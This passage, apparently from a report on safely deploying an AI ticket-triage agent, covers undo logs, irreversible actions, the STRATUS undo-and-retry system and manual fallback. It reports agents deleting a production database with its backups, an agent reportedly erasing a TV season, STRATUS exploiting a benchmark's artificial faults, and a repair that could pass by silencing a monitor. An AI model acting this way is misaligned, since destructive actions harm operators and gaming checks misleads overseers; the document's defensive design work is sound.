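In stage 1, the checker should choose a team before seeing the AI's suggestion, as in the blind audit.

### Undo logs

An undo log records what each action changed and how to change it back. For a ticket, it needs the old and new values of each field, the time and the model version. It should also list everything the change set off, such as an email to the user or a script that ran automatically.

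Logging the old value doesn't guarantee that staff can restore it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for an exact restoration:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever has to undo the action already has permission to write that state back.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Waghmare and Sufi used a five-level scale to rate 536 tools that AI agents can use. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers actions such as reading data that leave nothing to undo. Of the other 203, 31 were in the class for actions that can be exactly restored, and 115 were in the highest class, which includes sending information to outsiders. These ratings are a draft made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, his ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were higher for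 67. The share of tools with reversible effects is therefore uncertain and may be lower than the draft suggests.

Many tools come with their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, 20 had labels implying that no approval was needed, but the draft ratings required approval. A provider should check what a tool does before letting an agent use it without approval.

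Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with text files, restoring the version from before the agent's edit erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against the old copy would have found nothing wrong.

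The same could happen with a ticket. Suppose the AI lowers a priority on Monday and a technician adds notes on Tuesday. Restoring Monday's copy of the ticket would delete the notes. The software should instead restore only the priority field, and only if it still holds the value the AI set. Otherwise, a person should decide.

### Actions that nobody can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or the compensation costs too much. Reversibility depends on the agent's tools, so a provider can sort the tools on this basis before the agent runs. At Meta, closing off the data could not undo the exposure, because people had already read it. The remedy in such cases is to limit the harm and tell the people affected, but the best protection is to require approval before the agent acts.

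Deleted data can often be recovered, but only if there is a working backup that the agent can't reach. RIAMO mentions an April 2026 case in which an agent at the company PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups within seconds. In October 2026 a Swedish reality show lost its finished season shortly after the production company gave an AI agent access to its server, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system but did not rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the team had to edit the whole season again. A provider should keep backups under separate credentials and regularly practise restoring from them.

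### STRATUS: undo and retry

An agent that repairs live systems can also reverse its own failed attempts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, present a system with separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing the repair. Its rule is that a failed attempt must not leave the system worse than before. It measures severity as

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service-level agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

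where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each problem matters. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. A repair attempt works as follows:

1. The system records its current state and severity.
2. The repair agent runs a plan of up to 20 commands, and the system stores each change on a stack.
3. If severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try another plan.

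For example, a software upgrade might raise severity from 15 to 22 while servers restart, then bring it down to 11. STRATUS would keep that change. If a faulty version raised severity from 15 to 30, STRATUS would return the system to 15. Customers would still get worse service until then.

This works only if every action has a reliable undo. STRATUS therefore blocks destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent make changes at a time.

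Chen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first undid the failed attempt, probably because each bad repair made the next one harder. The best competing agent solved six of the 13 problems. With so few problems, STRATUS's true success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 91%, but the gap between three and nine problems solved is still encouraging.

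STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems from ITBench, but that result is weaker. In eight problems it took advantage of the test's artificial faults, which disappeared when the affected software restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, cites STRATUS among its recommended practices for AI agents and notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

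The guarantee also covers only what the severity formula measures. A repair that clears every alert but loses some customer records would count as a success, and so would a change that makes things look better by silencing a monitor. If an engineer is fixing the same server at the same time, the undo agent could reverse part of her work.

Undo-and-retry would be difficult to apply to triage. A failed server repair usually shows up in the measurements within minutes, so the software can detect the failure and undo the repair. Sending a ticket to a disbanded team doesn't change those measurements. The provider can log the decision and make it easy to reverse, but a person or an alarm still has to detect the error.

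### Manual fallback

Switching off one category adds 24 minutes of work a day for the provider. If it has to switch off the whole model, people must triage all 10,000 tickets a month, or about 333 a day. At two minutes each, that takes about 11 hours a day, compared with just over an hour for the 33 or so tickets they normally review. One person can handle 30 tickets an hour, but about 42 would arrive in each hour of an eight-hour day. The provider therefore needs at least two people on each shift who can leave their other work to triage. If triage from scratch takes four minutes instead of two, it needs at least three.

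These people also need practice. Softtech's clerks took about two and a half months to recover their accuracy after a reorganisation, even though they assigned tickets every day. Staff who have spent a year only approving an AI's suggestions may not know which team does what. The blind audit provides some practice, so the provider should rotate the audit among them. It could also switch off the AI for an hour every few months and measure how quickly the queue grows, to test both the staff and the off switch.

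They need information that doesn't depend on the AI or the ticketing system, including current lists of teams and on-call numbers and each customer's priority table. They also have to follow the usual safety rules. Erman and colleagues list failures that can leave a service looking healthy, including a fallback mode that quietly relaxes policy enforcement. On a service desk, this could mean skipping identity checks on password resets because the queue is long.

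A recent outage not caused by AI shows what fallback can look like. Microsoft 365 was disrupted for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. Residents of Hamilton, New Zealand, could still pay bills at the city council's counter, and staff at NHS Supply Chain, which supplies English hospitals, could telephone customers. When Microsoft began restoring its services, Hamilton kept its own online services closed over the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks.

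The article warns that an AI agent may blindly retry unfinished tasks when its connection returns and place the same order twice. A triage agent could likewise reset a password again or restart a server that staff have already repaired. Before the provider switches the agent back on, staff should mark every ticket they handled by hand and cancel any actions still in its queue.
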